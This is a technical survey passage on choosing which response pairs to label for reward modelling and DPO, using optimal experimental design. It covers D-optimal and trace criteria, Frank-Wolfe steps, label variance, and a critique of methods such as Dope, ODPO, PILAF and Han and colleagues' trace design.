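In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that D-optimality and G-optimality select the same designs when every measurement has the same noise. Comparisons violate this condition, which is why the two criteria disagree in the table. The theorem still applies if one multiplies each pair's variance by its label variance. This gives the pair's *sensitivity*,

$$v_i(\mu)=s'(\Delta_i)\;g_i^{\top}M(\mu)^{-1}g_i.$$

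If there are $d$ parameters and the gradient differences of the candidates span all $d$ directions, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The design $\mu$ maximises $\log\det M(\mu)$.
2. The design $\mu$ minimises the largest sensitivity, $\max_i v_i(\mu)$.
3. The largest sensitivity equals $d$.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) gives a short proof of a more general version. The average sensitivity, weighted by the design, is always $\sum_i\mu_iv_i=\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M)=d$, so the largest sensitivity can't be below $d$. Sensitivity is also the derivative of $\log\det M$ with respect to $\mu_i$. If some pair had a sensitivity above $d$, moving a few labels to it would raise the determinant, so no pair has a sensitivity above $d$ at the maximum.

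The third statement lets us check whether a design is optimal by computing its largest sensitivity and comparing it with $d$, without searching for a better design. The theorem also guarantees that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, no matter how many candidates there are.

### One Frank-Wolfe step

The function $\log\det M(\mu)$ is concave, so it has no misleading local maxima. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm maximises it by repeating a simple step:

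1. Compute the sensitivity of every candidate under the current design.
2. Pick the candidate with the largest sensitivity, $v$.
3. Multiply all current shares by $1-\gamma$ and give the freed share $\gamma$ to that candidate. The best choice is $\gamma=\dfrac{v-d}{d\,(v-1)}$.
4. Stop when the largest sensitivity is close enough to $d$.

Suppose the two-feature example has a third candidate pair, in which one response is better by 1 in both correctness and brevity. Its reward gap is 2, so its label variance is 0.105. When the labels are split evenly between the original two pairs, both have a sensitivity of 2, which is $d$. The third pair's sensitivity is 2.84 because it provides information about both weights, so the even split is no longer optimal. The formula gives $\gamma=0.23$, and the shares become 38.6%, 38.6% and 22.8%. This step raises the determinant by 10%. The sensitivities are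 now 1.76, 2.24 and 2.00, so the next step adds labels to the brevity pair. The shares converge to 28% for correctness, 44% for brevity and 28% for the combined pair.

### Local optimality

Computing these sensitivities requires the label variances, which depend on the true rewards that the labels are meant to estimate. In ordinary linear regression with constant noise, the best design depends only on known features, so one can compute it in advance. For comparisons, a design is only *locally optimal*, meaning that it is optimal for one particular set of rewards.

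A wrong guess can be expensive. Suppose the reward is a single feature with an unknown positive weight. As the background section showed, the most informative pair has a reward gap of about 2.4, so with a weight of 1 the best pair differs by 2.4 in the feature. The table shows how many times more labels three designs need than the best design for the true weight:

| Feature differences labelled | True weight 1/3 | True weight 1 | True weight 3 |
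|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 only (best for weight 1) | 3.2 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.8, 2.4 and 7.2 in equal shares | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 7.2 only (label variance ignored) | 1 | 11 | over 2 million |

Underestimating the weight by a factor of three loses much more information than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true weight is higher than expected, nearly every comparison has an obvious winner, so its label adds little.

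The simplest remedy is to *plug in* the current estimate of the rewards and compute the design as if it were correct. This makes sense if one already has a decent reward model. One can also label a batch, refit the model, recompute the design and repeat. The design then improves as the estimate does, but annotators have to wait between batches.

A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a prior distribution, for example by maximising the expected value of $\log\det M$. If the three weights in the table are equally likely, the even mixture of differences does better on this criterion than any single difference. Averaging tends to spread the labels over several sizes of gap. The result depends on the prior, and it isn't obvious what prior to choose for a language model.

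The remaining option is to drop the label variance and maximise $\log\det\sum_i\mu_i\,g_ig_i^\top$. This treats every pair as equally noisy, so the design depends only on the features. The resulting design can be very poor in an extreme case (bottom row).

### Designs computed before any label arrives

Dope, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, chooses which questions to send to annotators without using the label variance. The annotator ranks all $K$ answers to each question. The labels follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings, and the reward is linear in known features. Dope represents each question by a matrix $A_i$ whose columns are the feature differences between all pairs of its answers. It samples questions from the distribution $\mu$ that maximises $\log\det\sum_i\mu_iA_iA_i^\top$. A question is worth sending to annotators if its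 answers differ in ways that other questions don't cover. Computing the distribution took 5 seconds for 100 questions and 50 seconds for 800.

The paper proves that the largest squared error in the estimated reward gaps, summed over the pairs of answers to a question, is of order $K^6d^2/n$, up to a term for the confidence level. Uniform sampling can do much worse. If only one of $L$ questions tells us anything about some feature, uniform sampling asks that question only once in $L$ draws, and the same proof gives a rate of $dL/n$. The paper also bounds the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs by a sum of terms

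$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\Delta^2n}{CK^4d}+d\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. These terms fall exponentially in $n$, but each exceeds 1 until $n$ is larger than $CK^4d^2/\Delta^2$. With 36 features, two answers and a gap of 0.5, that is about 83,000 times $C$, whereas the experiments used at most 1,000 rankings. So the bound can't explain the experimental results.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two preference datasets. On Nectar, with five answers per question, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the ranking loss that the best competing method reached with 500. On Anthropic's dataset, with two answers per question, Dope needed 300 labels to match what uniform sampling and two other methods reached with 1,000.

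These are large savings, but the tests were favourable to the method. The experiments reduced the embedding of each question and answer from 768 numbers to 10 for Nectar and 6 for Anthropic's data. The features were all products of a question number with an answer number, giving 100 for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic's data. Simulated annotators then labelled the pairs using a reward that was linear in these features and fitted to the real preferences. The learner therefore used exactly the features that determined the labels, which wouldn't be true with human annotators.

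*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier et al., 2024) applies the same criterion to pairs of responses instead of whole questions. Its method, ODPO, starts from a pool of prompts with several responses each. It takes features from an encoder or from a language model without its last layer, and computes the feature difference for every pair of responses to the same prompt. It then uses Frank-Wolfe to find a nearly D-optimal design over these differences, again without $s'$, and sends each pair to the annotators as many times as the design requires. It fits the reward once, after the annotators have labeled the pairs.

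Each pair gets $n\mu_i$ labels, rounded up. Followed literally, this rule would give every candidate pair at least one label, which would defeat the purpose. The pseudocode starts Frank-Wolfe from a uniform design, and each step shrinks the share of an unselected pair without making it zero. A working version would have to discard the tiny shares before rounding.

ODPO's guarantee concerns the response that the fitted reward ranks highest for each prompt. For the worst prompt, this response's shortfall in true reward is at most of order $d/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithm. Scheid and colleagues also prove that for any method there is some problem on which the shortfall is at least $d\,e^{-5}/(4\sqrt n)$, provided that $d\ge16$ and $n\ge d^2$. No method can therefore improve on ODPO's worst-case rate by more than the logarithm. However, the leading constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017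 in the lower bound. Even with 16 features, it takes nearly a million labels for the upper bound on the expected shortfall to fall below 2, the largest shortfall the assumptions allow. The 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments.

Both methods need to know the candidates in advance. Scheid and colleagues show why with an example in which prompts arrive one at a time and each allows one comparison. The responses to every prompt except the last differ along one direction, and the responses to the last prompt differ along another. A single label can't reliably settle which of the last prompt's responses is better, however the method chose the earlier pairs. In online alignment, responses come from a policy that keeps changing, so a design can be optimal only for the current pool.

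### Designs that use the labels so far

Liu and colleagues keep the label variance and update it as labels arrive. Their method chooses both a pair of responses and the annotator who judges it. It models the reward as linear in features from a pretrained language model, and gives each annotator a rationality $\kappa$ for each type of question, such as law or music. The probability of preferring the first response is $s(\kappa\Delta)$, the same form as the attention factor in the background section, so the information from one label is $\kappa^2s'(\kappa\Delta)\,g\,g^\top$.

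At each step, the method refits the reward, computes this matrix for every combination of pair and annotator, and picks the combination that most increases the determinant of the total information. By a standard identity for determinants, this is the combination with the largest sensitivity. So each label is a Frank-Wolfe step, but with $\gamma=1/t$, because label $t$ makes up $1/t$ of the labels so far.

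To save computing time, a batched version selects the highest-scoring combinations all at once. This can fill the batch with near-duplicates, because similar pairs have similar scores until one of them is labeled.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator isn't always the most informative. When the reward gap between two responses is 4, a label from an annotator with $\kappa=1$ provides information of $0.018\,g\,g^\top$, while a label from one with $\kappa=0.6$ provides $0.027\,g\,g^\top$. The more rational annotator nearly always picks the better response, so the label shows which response is better but little about the size of the gap. For near-ties, the more rational annotator is more informative. They conclude that one shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges for questions about law. That conclusion holds only if less expert annotators make random mistakes. If they share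 a misconception, their labels will bias the learned reward, which the theorem doesn't account for.

The method's main guarantee is that, as the number of labels grows, the estimation error approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse information matrix of the true D-optimal design. In the limit, the method does as well by this criterion as if it had known the rewards from the start. The theorem assumes known values of $\kappa$, which in practice must be estimated from earlier labels. It also holds only for a fixed number of features and does not bound how many labels are needed to get close to the limit. In experiments on several preference datasets, including one that records which annotator gave each label, Liu and colleagues report better reward estimates and better selection among sampled responses than baselines.

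Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt D-optimal design to DPO. They treat the policy as log-linear in the features from its last layer, so that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$. With $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, the implicit gap is

$$\Delta_\theta=\beta\Big(\theta^\top z-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big),$$

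and the information from one label is $\beta^2s'(\Delta_\theta)\,z\,z^\top$. This is the matrix for logistic regression with an offset for the reference policy. At the start of training, when every implicit gap is zero, the plug-in design is the same as one without $s'$.

The candidates are prompts with two responses each. One version of the method, ADPO, requests labels as it selects pairs. The other, ADPO+, selects a subset of pairs that already have labels, which reduces the computation needed for training and lets the design use those labels. Kveton and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated log-odds of a preference is of order $d/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis allows only one label per prompt, whereas an optimal design might label a few pairs many times, so they have to assume that the prompts and responses are diverse enough to compensate for the limit.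 They report good results for log-linear policies, which satisfy the theory's assumptions, and for language models.

Shen and colleagues also plug in current estimates, but for the last layer of a reward model instead of a policy. They look for the batch of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. They compute this matrix as if the features were fixed, although retraining the network changes them. In experiments with several open language models, the method performed well compared with other selection rules. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also made labelling noticeably more efficient. DPO can't easily use such comparisons, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ no longer cancels.

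### The cost of ignoring label variance

Liu et al. criticise Mukherjee et al. and Scheid et al. for leaving out $s'$, and point out that the resulting designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal. They are right, because the matrix these designs optimise isn't the information matrix of the labels.

But the loss is limited if no reward gap exceeds some bound $R$. Every label variance then lies between $s'(R)$ and 0.25, so the true information matrix is between $s'(R)$ and 0.25 times the matrix without $s'$. A D-optimal design without $s'$ therefore needs at most $0.25/s'(R)$ times as many labels as one with $s'$ to reach the same determinant. Both papers assume that the feature vectors and the parameter vector have length at most 1, which limits the gaps to 2 and the factor to 2.4. For gaps up to 4, the factor could reach 14.

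The loss is usually smaller than this bound. In the example with three pairs, the design without $s'$ gives each pair a third of the labels and needs only 2% more labels than the optimal design. The loss is large when some candidates differ along the same direction but by very different amounts. Without $s'$, the design always selects the largest of these differences, which may belong to the pair whose winner is most obvious.

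The criticism is consistent with the claim that ODPO is optimal. Scheid and colleagues mean that no method has a better worst-case rate, and a constant factor such as 2.4 doesn't affect a rate. The problems in their lower bound also have reward gaps of at most $2d/\sqrt n$, so as $n$ grows, all pairs approach ties and all label variances approach 0.25. Ignoring the label variance therefore makes almost no difference in these problems, which are the hardest for the worst-case rate.

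Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cost in a simulation with 36 features, two answers per question and 500 labels. They compared Dope with a design that used the true rewards and with plug-in designs. The plug-in designs began like Dope, then estimated the rewards once and used a D-optimal design with $s'$ for the remaining labels. The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Design | Largest squared error in a reward gap | Pairs in the wrong order |
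|---|---|---|
| True rewards known | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| Dope, without $s'$ | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Plug-in after 400 labels | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Plug-in after 300 labels | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in after 200 labels | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in after 100 labels | 100.4 | 14.2% |

Knowing the label variances would help considerably. Squared errors shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so Dope would need about 70% more labels to match the design with known rewards. But with 36 unknown weights, an estimate from 100 labels is so poor that using it is much worse than ignoring $s'$. Even after 300 or 400 labels, the plug-in design has a larger worst error than Dope and orders the pairs about as well. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that plug-in designs aren't worth the extra complexity.

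That conclusion may be too broad, because their plug-in design revises its estimate only once and starts with no knowledge of the rewards. The method of Liu and colleagues updates after every label or batch, and their experiments include a D-optimal baseline without $s'$. Language model developers also often have a reward model or a partly trained policy from earlier rounds. It seems sensible to ignore the label variance in the first batch and use it once the reward estimates predict new labels well.

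## Where reweighting and optimal design agree and where they part

PILAF gives extra labels to pairs with a large reward gap, whereas Fisher information, for a fixed gradient difference $g$, is highest for pairs with no reward gap.

The conflict disappears once one multiplies the number of labels by the information in each. The weight $1/s'(\Delta)$ that Feng and colleagues use cancels the label variance, so the information matrix has the same shape as the spread of reward gradients under the policy, and the training step points in the direction that raises $J$. But this weighting does not guarantee that the total information is large, and the sampler collects most of its labels where each one is least informative.

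In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4, and the policy's implicit rewards are already correct. If we leave out identical pairs, T-PILAF uses 75% of its labels to compare A with C, where C has a 98% chance of winning. The average label variance falls from 0.076 under ordinary sampling to 0.040. Since all three gradient differences have the same length here, a T-PILAF label carries about half as much information as an ordinary one.

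Experiments on existing data don't clearly favour small gaps either. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* notes that earlier studies disagree, and tests the question using a reward model as ground truth. Pairs with larger gaps consistently trained better models, especially when the base model was small, and training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. These results are compatible with the Fisher formula, because pairs with large gaps usually have long gradient differences too. They aren't evidence for the inverse-variance weight, which keeps the near-ties and only changes the proportions. They also bear more on reducing the amount of training than the amount of labelling, since finding the easiest pairs requires knowing the rewards.

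### The trace criterion

To compare samplers, we need to know how much policy value each one is expected to lose. If the fitted parameters are off by a small vector $h$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2\beta}h^\top\Sigma_*h$, as the section on the inverse-variance weight showed. Han and colleagues express the same quantity through the policy's Fisher information,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]\Big]=\frac{\Sigma_*}{\beta^2}.$$

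This matrix measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in each parameter direction. The loss becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}h^\top F h$, and the covariance of $h$ is approximately $M(\mu)^{-1}/n$. Averaging over the labels therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,M(\mu)^{-1}\big).$$

The trace on the right is the *trace criterion*, the weighted form of A-optimality from the previous section. The weight on each direction is the policy's sensitivity to it.

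Optimising the trace differs from matching the information to the curvature. Suppose two independent parameter directions have policy curvatures 16 and 1, and each label gives one unit of information about one of them. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is $16/p+1/(1-p)$.

| Allocation | Share on curvature 16 | Contribution of each direction | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
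| Matching the curvature | 94% | 17 + 17 | 34 |
| Equal (D-optimal) | 50% | 32 + 2 | 34 |
| Square root of the curvature, 4 to 1 | 80% | 20 + 5 | 25 |

The square-root allocation is the best possible, and reaches the same expected loss as matching with about 26% fewer labels (735 instead of 1,000). Matching gives the second direction only one label in seventeen. Moving some labels there from the first direction raises the first direction's contribution to the loss by 3 and lowers the second's by 12.

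For any $d$ independent directions with curvatures $c_i$, matching and equal allocation give the same trace, $d\sum_i c_i$, while the square-root rule gives $\big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\big)^2$. The reduction is at most half for two directions, but it can be larger when there are many directions with very different curvatures. For 100 directions whose curvatures fall off as $1/i^2$, it is 84%.

These numbers are only an illustration. They assume that the curvature is known, that each label informs only one direction, and that all labels have the same variance. The assumption most likely to fail is that a label on the low-curvature direction is as informative as one on the other. A curvature of 16 instead of 1 means that the policy's responses vary four times as much along that direction, so typical pairs also differ four times as much along it and carry 16 times the information. If only typical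 pairs are available, an equal split of the labels is best, and the resulting information is proportional to the curvature. Matching is then optimal, and a 4-to-1 split would need 56% more labels. The saving therefore depends on finding unusual pairs that are highly informative about directions in which the policy's responses rarely differ. A sampler can look for such pairs if it selects from a large pool instead of labeling whatever it generates.

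### The bounds of Han, Goyal and Ma

The approximate formula for the expected loss holds as the number of labels grows. Han and colleagues prove bounds for a finite number, using a simpler design matrix that leaves out the label variance:

$$G(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[g\,g^\top\big].$$

For DPO, the lost value is at most a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(FG^{-1})/n$ with high probability, where the inverse covers only the learnable directions, meaning those that comparisons can inform. For any method of fitting a policy to the labels, the lost value averaged over a prior distribution of true parameters is at least another constant times the average of $\mathrm{tr}(FG^{-1})/n$. These bounds apply to every design that covers all the learnable directions, whereas PILAF's theorems give an upper bound for one sampler.

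The proof has three steps. It begins with the identity that the lost value is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the fitted policy and the optimal one, and bounds this divergence above and below by multiples of $h^\top F h$. The argument for these bounds mistakenly treats the curvature of the loss as $\beta$ times the policy's Fisher information at every parameter setting, which is true only at the optimum. With two equally good responses, for example, the curvature is negative once the policy gives one of them more than about 82% probability, but Fisher information is never negative. For log-linear policies the bounds still hold, because one can expand around the fitted policy instead of the optimal one.

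The next step is to bound the covariance of $h$. At the minimum of the DPO loss, $h$ equals the noise in the gradient divided by the curvature of the loss. The noise has covariance at most $G/(4n)$, and if no implicit gap exceeds $R$, the curvature is at least about $s'(R)\,G$. The covariance of $h$ is therefore at most a constant times $G^{-1}/n$. For a general network the loss can have several minima, so Han and colleagues assume that the expected loss has only one global minimum and show that, with enough labels, the fitted parameters are close to it.

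The lower bound comes from the van Trees inequality. When the true parameters follow a known prior, the average error of any estimate is at least the inverse of the total information in the labels and the prior. The labels supply at most $nG/4$, and the prior's share becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

The two bounds, which Han and colleagues describe as matching, do match up to constants for log-linear policies. For general policies, the appendix shows that the constant in the upper bound contains the number of learnable directions divided by the allowed failure probability. With 128 directions and a failure probability of 5%, that factor is 2,560. It is the same for every design, so it doesn't change which design has the smallest trace, but the upper bound may be far above the actual loss. The theorem also requires a number of labels that grows with the total number of parameters. A network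 with hundreds of millions of parameters is well outside the range where this requirement is met, so there the theorem only motivates the criterion.

The paper claims to be the first to apply offline experimental design to choosing comparisons for this kind of training with a criterion tied to the final policy. Earlier work had already connected design and policy quality in a broader setting. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a 2024 method by Zhan and colleagues that uses optimal design to bound how far the learned policy falls short, but the method relies on a maximisation that nobody can compute efficiently. The new paper's claim is probably right for the narrower setting. The earlier bounds on the shortfall shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, while the new one shrinks as $1/n$. The KL penalty plausibly explains this difference, because it makes the optimal policy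 change smoothly with the reward, so the shortfall grows only quadratically with small errors.

Most design methods for preference learning have guarantees about quantities other than the policy's value. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) mentions a guarantee on the worst-case logit error for D-optimal design in DPO. Such a guarantee gives no extra weight to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

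### Leaving out the label variance

Replacing $M$ with $G$ ignores the label variance, as Dope and ODPO do. Because rewards are bounded, the proof can absorb the difference into its constants, but those constants can be large. The label variance alone puts a factor of $(0.25/s'(R))^2$ between the two bounds, which is 5.7 for gaps up to 2 and 200 for gaps up to 4. A sharper proof could reduce the 200 to 14, since the same label variance determines both the noise and the curvature. Even so, the bounds are too far apart to show that a trace of 25 is better than one of 34. That comparison requires the large-sample formula with the full matrix $M$.

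The three-response example shows how much omitting $s'$ matters in a simple case. When the responses are equally likely, the criterion without $s'$ gives each pair a third of the labels, by symmetry. Ordinary sampling does the same if one discards pairs of identical responses. The table compares this allocation with T-PILAF and with the design that minimises the full trace, assuming that the policy's rewards are correct.

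| Design | Rewards 0, 1, 2: share on A and C | Labels needed | Rewards 0, 2, 4: share on A and C | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest trace, with $s'$ | 28% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Equal shares (smallest trace without $s'$) | 33% | 1.00 | 33% | 1.22 |
| T-PILAF | 48% | 1.06 | 75% | 1.99 |

When the rewards are close, the choice hardly matters. When they are further apart, the best design never compares A with C, because the gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps, and comparing the closer pairs determines it with fewer labels. T-PILAF then needs twice as many labels as the best design. The example is somewhat unfair to T-PILAF, which is meant for a policy that is still wrong and has to move in a useful direction, whereas the only remaining task here is to estimate the rewards precisely.

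One can also test any design for optimality with a condition like the one for D-optimality. If a design has the smallest trace, the quantity

$$s'(\Delta)\;g^\top M^{-1}F\,M^{-1}g$$

is the same for every pair that receives labels, and no other candidate has a higher value. T-PILAF makes $M$ proportional to $F$, which simplifies this to $s'(\Delta)\,g^\top F^{-1}g$, up to a constant. That value is nearly zero for two responses that differ only by a comma, and T-PILAF sends such pairs to the annotator whenever the policy happens to produce them. Matching is therefore optimal only if all the pairs in use are about equally informative.

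### A design based on the reference policy

The trace criterion depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before labelling. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy, the only one available at that point, and argue that the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy close to it. Their second theorem bounds the trace of the resulting design by a constant squared times the smallest possible trace. The constant depends on how far the optimal parameters are from the reference parameters.

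How close the two policies are depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 1%, and the response's reward is 0.5 higher than the alternatives'. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 60%. Its variance is 0.0099 under the reference policy and 0.24 under the optimal one, so the plug-in design underestimates by a factor of 24 how important it is to learn the response's reward.

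The proof of the theorem also assumes that every possible design provides at least some minimum amount of information about every direction. This assumption fails for a design that puts all labels on one pair when there is more than one direction to learn. The failure doesn't matter for log-linear policies, because $G$ is then the same whichever policy one plugs in, but for other policies the theorem must be restricted to designs with adequate coverage.

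In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Generate several responses per prompt from the reference policy.
2. Represent each response by the model's last hidden state at its final token, and take $\beta$ times the difference between two such vectors as $g$.
3. Fit a linear model to the reference policy's log-probabilities, and use it to estimate $F$.
4. Minimise $\mathrm{tr}\big(F(\lambda I+G)^{-1}\big)$ with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, where the small number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.
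5. Draw the pairs to label with the resulting probabilities.

If each prompt has only two responses, the estimate of $F$ is a weighted average of the candidates' matrices $g\,g^\top$. Minimising the trace then means minimising the average uncertainty about the reward gaps in the pool, whereas G-optimality minimises the largest uncertainty.

### Experiments with the trace design

The synthetic experiments compare four ways of choosing pairs: the trace design with the true parameters, the plug-in trace design, uniform sampling over pairs, and sampling from the reference policy. The tabular version has a very uneven reference policy and rewards that are close together. Both trace designs lose little value and perform almost identically. Uniform sampling needs more labels, and sampling from the reference policy does badly and hardly improves with a larger budget. A version with prompts and linear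 features gives similar results, although uniform sampling falls behind mainly at small budgets.

The tabular setting suits the method. When rewards are close together, the label variance is nearly constant and the optimal policy stays near the reference policy, so neither omitting $s'$ nor plugging in the reference policy does much harm. Sampling from the reference policy still gave a poor result, although it is almost the same as PILAF's first round and roughly matches the curvature, so its loss should eventually shrink as $1/n$. Presumably the budgets were too small for this. A response that the policy rarely produces may appear in one comparison and win it, and maximum likelihood then assigns it an enormous reward. However, the uniform sampler in this experiment can choose among all possible responses, while a language model's pool contains only what the policy has generated.

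For a more realistic test, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first task, they used the trace design to select 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, and compared this with taking the first 175. In the second, they had 175 prompts with eight responses each. They used the trace design to select one of the 28 pairs per prompt and compared this with taking the first two responses. They trained with seven values of $\beta$ and repeated the whole procedure 30 times for the first task and 80 times for the second, with a new pool each time. The trace design gave a better tradeoff between reward and KL divergence in both tasks. The repetitions make this result more trustworthy than most in this literature, where a single run per method is common.

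The third experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, using 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. With 80,400 or 96,480 training pairs, choosing them by the trace design gave a higher win rate at every temperature than taking the first pairs in the pool. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about two percentage points. The agreement across temperatures is some reassurance, but the same trained models were used at each temperature, so it is little evidence of how much the outcome varies between training runs.

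This last experiment also tests the theory only loosely. The paper mainly proposes selecting pairs from a large, easily generated pool, but here the method chose a subset of a dataset that was already labeled. The budgets were half of the pool or more, and two random halves of a dataset already share about half their pairs. For the 128 features used here, there is an optimal design with at most 8,256 different pairs. If 80,400 pairs are drawn without replacement, about 90% of them must come from outside that design. If the computed design was at all concentrated, most of the training set was close to a random sample, and a test with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs would have been more informative.

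### Weak baselines and a missing comparison

The language-model experiments compare the trace design only with taking the first prompts, responses or pairs in the pool, which amounts to random selection. This is a respectable baseline, and even the two-stage rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which filters by the policy's uncertainty and then by reward margin, did not easily beat it. But the comparison can't show which part of the trace design helps. Choosing the two least similar responses might do just as well, since this also produces long gradient differences, and a D-optimal design on the same features would test whether weighting by $F$ adds anything. The experiments include neither of these baselines.

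PILAF is also missing, although Han and colleagues call it the closest work to theirs. The omission is understandable because PILAF has no effect in the first round of labelling, the round they study. A fair comparison would start from a partly trained policy, give both methods the same number of labels, and account for differences in the compute they use to generate responses. No such experiment seems to have been published as of October 2026.

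One could also combine the methods by generating a pool of responses from the current policy and its two tilted versions, then using the trace criterion, with label variances computed from the current implicit rewards, to choose which pairs to label. The tilted policies would add variety to the pool, and the selection would avoid near-duplicates and pairs with an obvious winner. However, choosing pairs this way would undo the gradient alignment unless the training loss corrected for the selection probabilities.

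The value bounds of PILAF and of Han and colleagues both require that some parameter setting reproduce the true reward gaps. No setting does so in the counterexample of Shi, Song and colleagues, and online DPO with the PILAF sampler ends exactly at the reference policy, so the labels have no lasting effect. The table lists the main approaches and their guarantees, which hold under each paper's own assumptions.

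| Approach | Objective | Candidate set | Adaptivity | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF (Feng and colleagues) | Make the DPO step follow the gradient of $J$ | Whatever the current policy and its tilted versions generate | Changes with the policy; no effect in the first round | Three forward passes per pair on average | For T-PILAF: gradient alignment to first order, value gap of order $d/n$ |
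| D-optimal design without $s'$ (Dope, ODPO) | Largest determinant of the average $g\,g^\top$ | Fixed pool | None | One optimisation before labelling | Bounds on errors in reward gaps or in the best response |
| D-optimal design with $s'$ (Liu and colleagues, ADPO) | Largest determinant of the estimated information matrix | Fixed pool | Updates after each label or batch | Repeated refitting and scoring of candidates | Asymptotic D-optimality (Liu and colleagues); log-odds error of order $d/\sqrt n$ (ADPO) |
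| Trace design (Han and colleagues) | Smallest $\mathrm{tr}(FG^{-1})$ | Fixed pool from the reference policy | None | Features, an estimate of $F$ and one optimisation | Upper and lower bounds on the value gap, both proportional to the trace divided by $n$ |

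## How on-policy sampling improves its own data

Ordinary online DPO neither weights nor selects its pairs. Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove that its data still improve from round to round, without deliberate exploration, if each batch is large enough. Training on such a batch moves the policy closer to the optimal policy, and pairs sampled from a policy near the optimum provide more information about the optimum per label.

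### Coverage as a ratio of covariances

The result concerns log-linear policies, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

with known features $\phi$ of length at most 1 and parameters $\theta$ of length at most $R$. Some $\theta^*$ reproduces the optimal policy exactly. (In this section $R$ limits the parameters, so reward gaps can be as large as $2\beta R$.)

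The *feature covariance* of a policy measures how much the features vary among its responses to the same prompt:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

For two independent draws from $\pi$, the average of $g\,g^\top$ is $2\beta^2V(\pi)$, so $V(\pi)$ is the design matrix $G$ from the previous section apart from a constant. For the optimal policy, $V(\pi^*)$ is the Fisher information $F$, which determines how much an error in each direction costs. The *coverage coefficient* of $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

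$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi).$$

The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variance of the optimal policy's responses to the variance of $\pi$'s responses. At $C=1$, pairs from $\pi$ are at least as informative in every direction as pairs from the optimal policy. A large $C$ means that $\pi$'s responses vary much less than the optimal policy's in at least one direction. The trace criterion without label variance sums these ratios over the directions, whereas coverage takes only the largest.

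In the previous section's example with $\beta=0.1$ and just two responses, the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 1% and the optimal policy gives it 60%. With a single feature that distinguishes the two responses, the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 24. Only 2% of its pairs contain both responses, compared with 48% of the optimal policy's pairs.

The table shows the effect of one round of labels from the reference policy in this example. The ends of each range are the values when the fitted policy's log-odds are one standard error too low and one standard error too high.

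| Labels in the round | Pairs with both responses | Probability of the better response afterwards | Coverage coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.4% to 99.4% | 17 to 38 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 26% to 87% | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,980 | 49% to 70% | 1.0 to 1.2 |

After 10,000 labels, the next batch contains at least ten times as many informative pairs. With only 1,000 labels, coverage may get worse, because the fitted policy can put almost all its probability on one response after just twenty comparisons. The theorem therefore requires a minimum batch size.

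### One round of the recursion

Let $C_*(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Suppose the current policy is within $r_k$. Kim and colleagues bound the next error as follows:

1. Maximum likelihood predicts win probabilities accurately on the kind of pairs in the batch. With $n$ labels, the mean squared error in the win probability is of order $d/n$, up to a logarithm.
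2. Dividing by the slope of the sigmoid converts this into an error in the reward gap. For the largest possible gaps, this multiplies the squared error by a factor of order $e^{4\beta R}$.
3. If the new parameters differ from $\theta^*$ by $h$, the mean squared gap error on the batch's kind of pairs is $2\beta^2\,h^\top V(\pi_k)\,h$. The labels therefore limit $h$ only in directions in which the current policy's responses vary.
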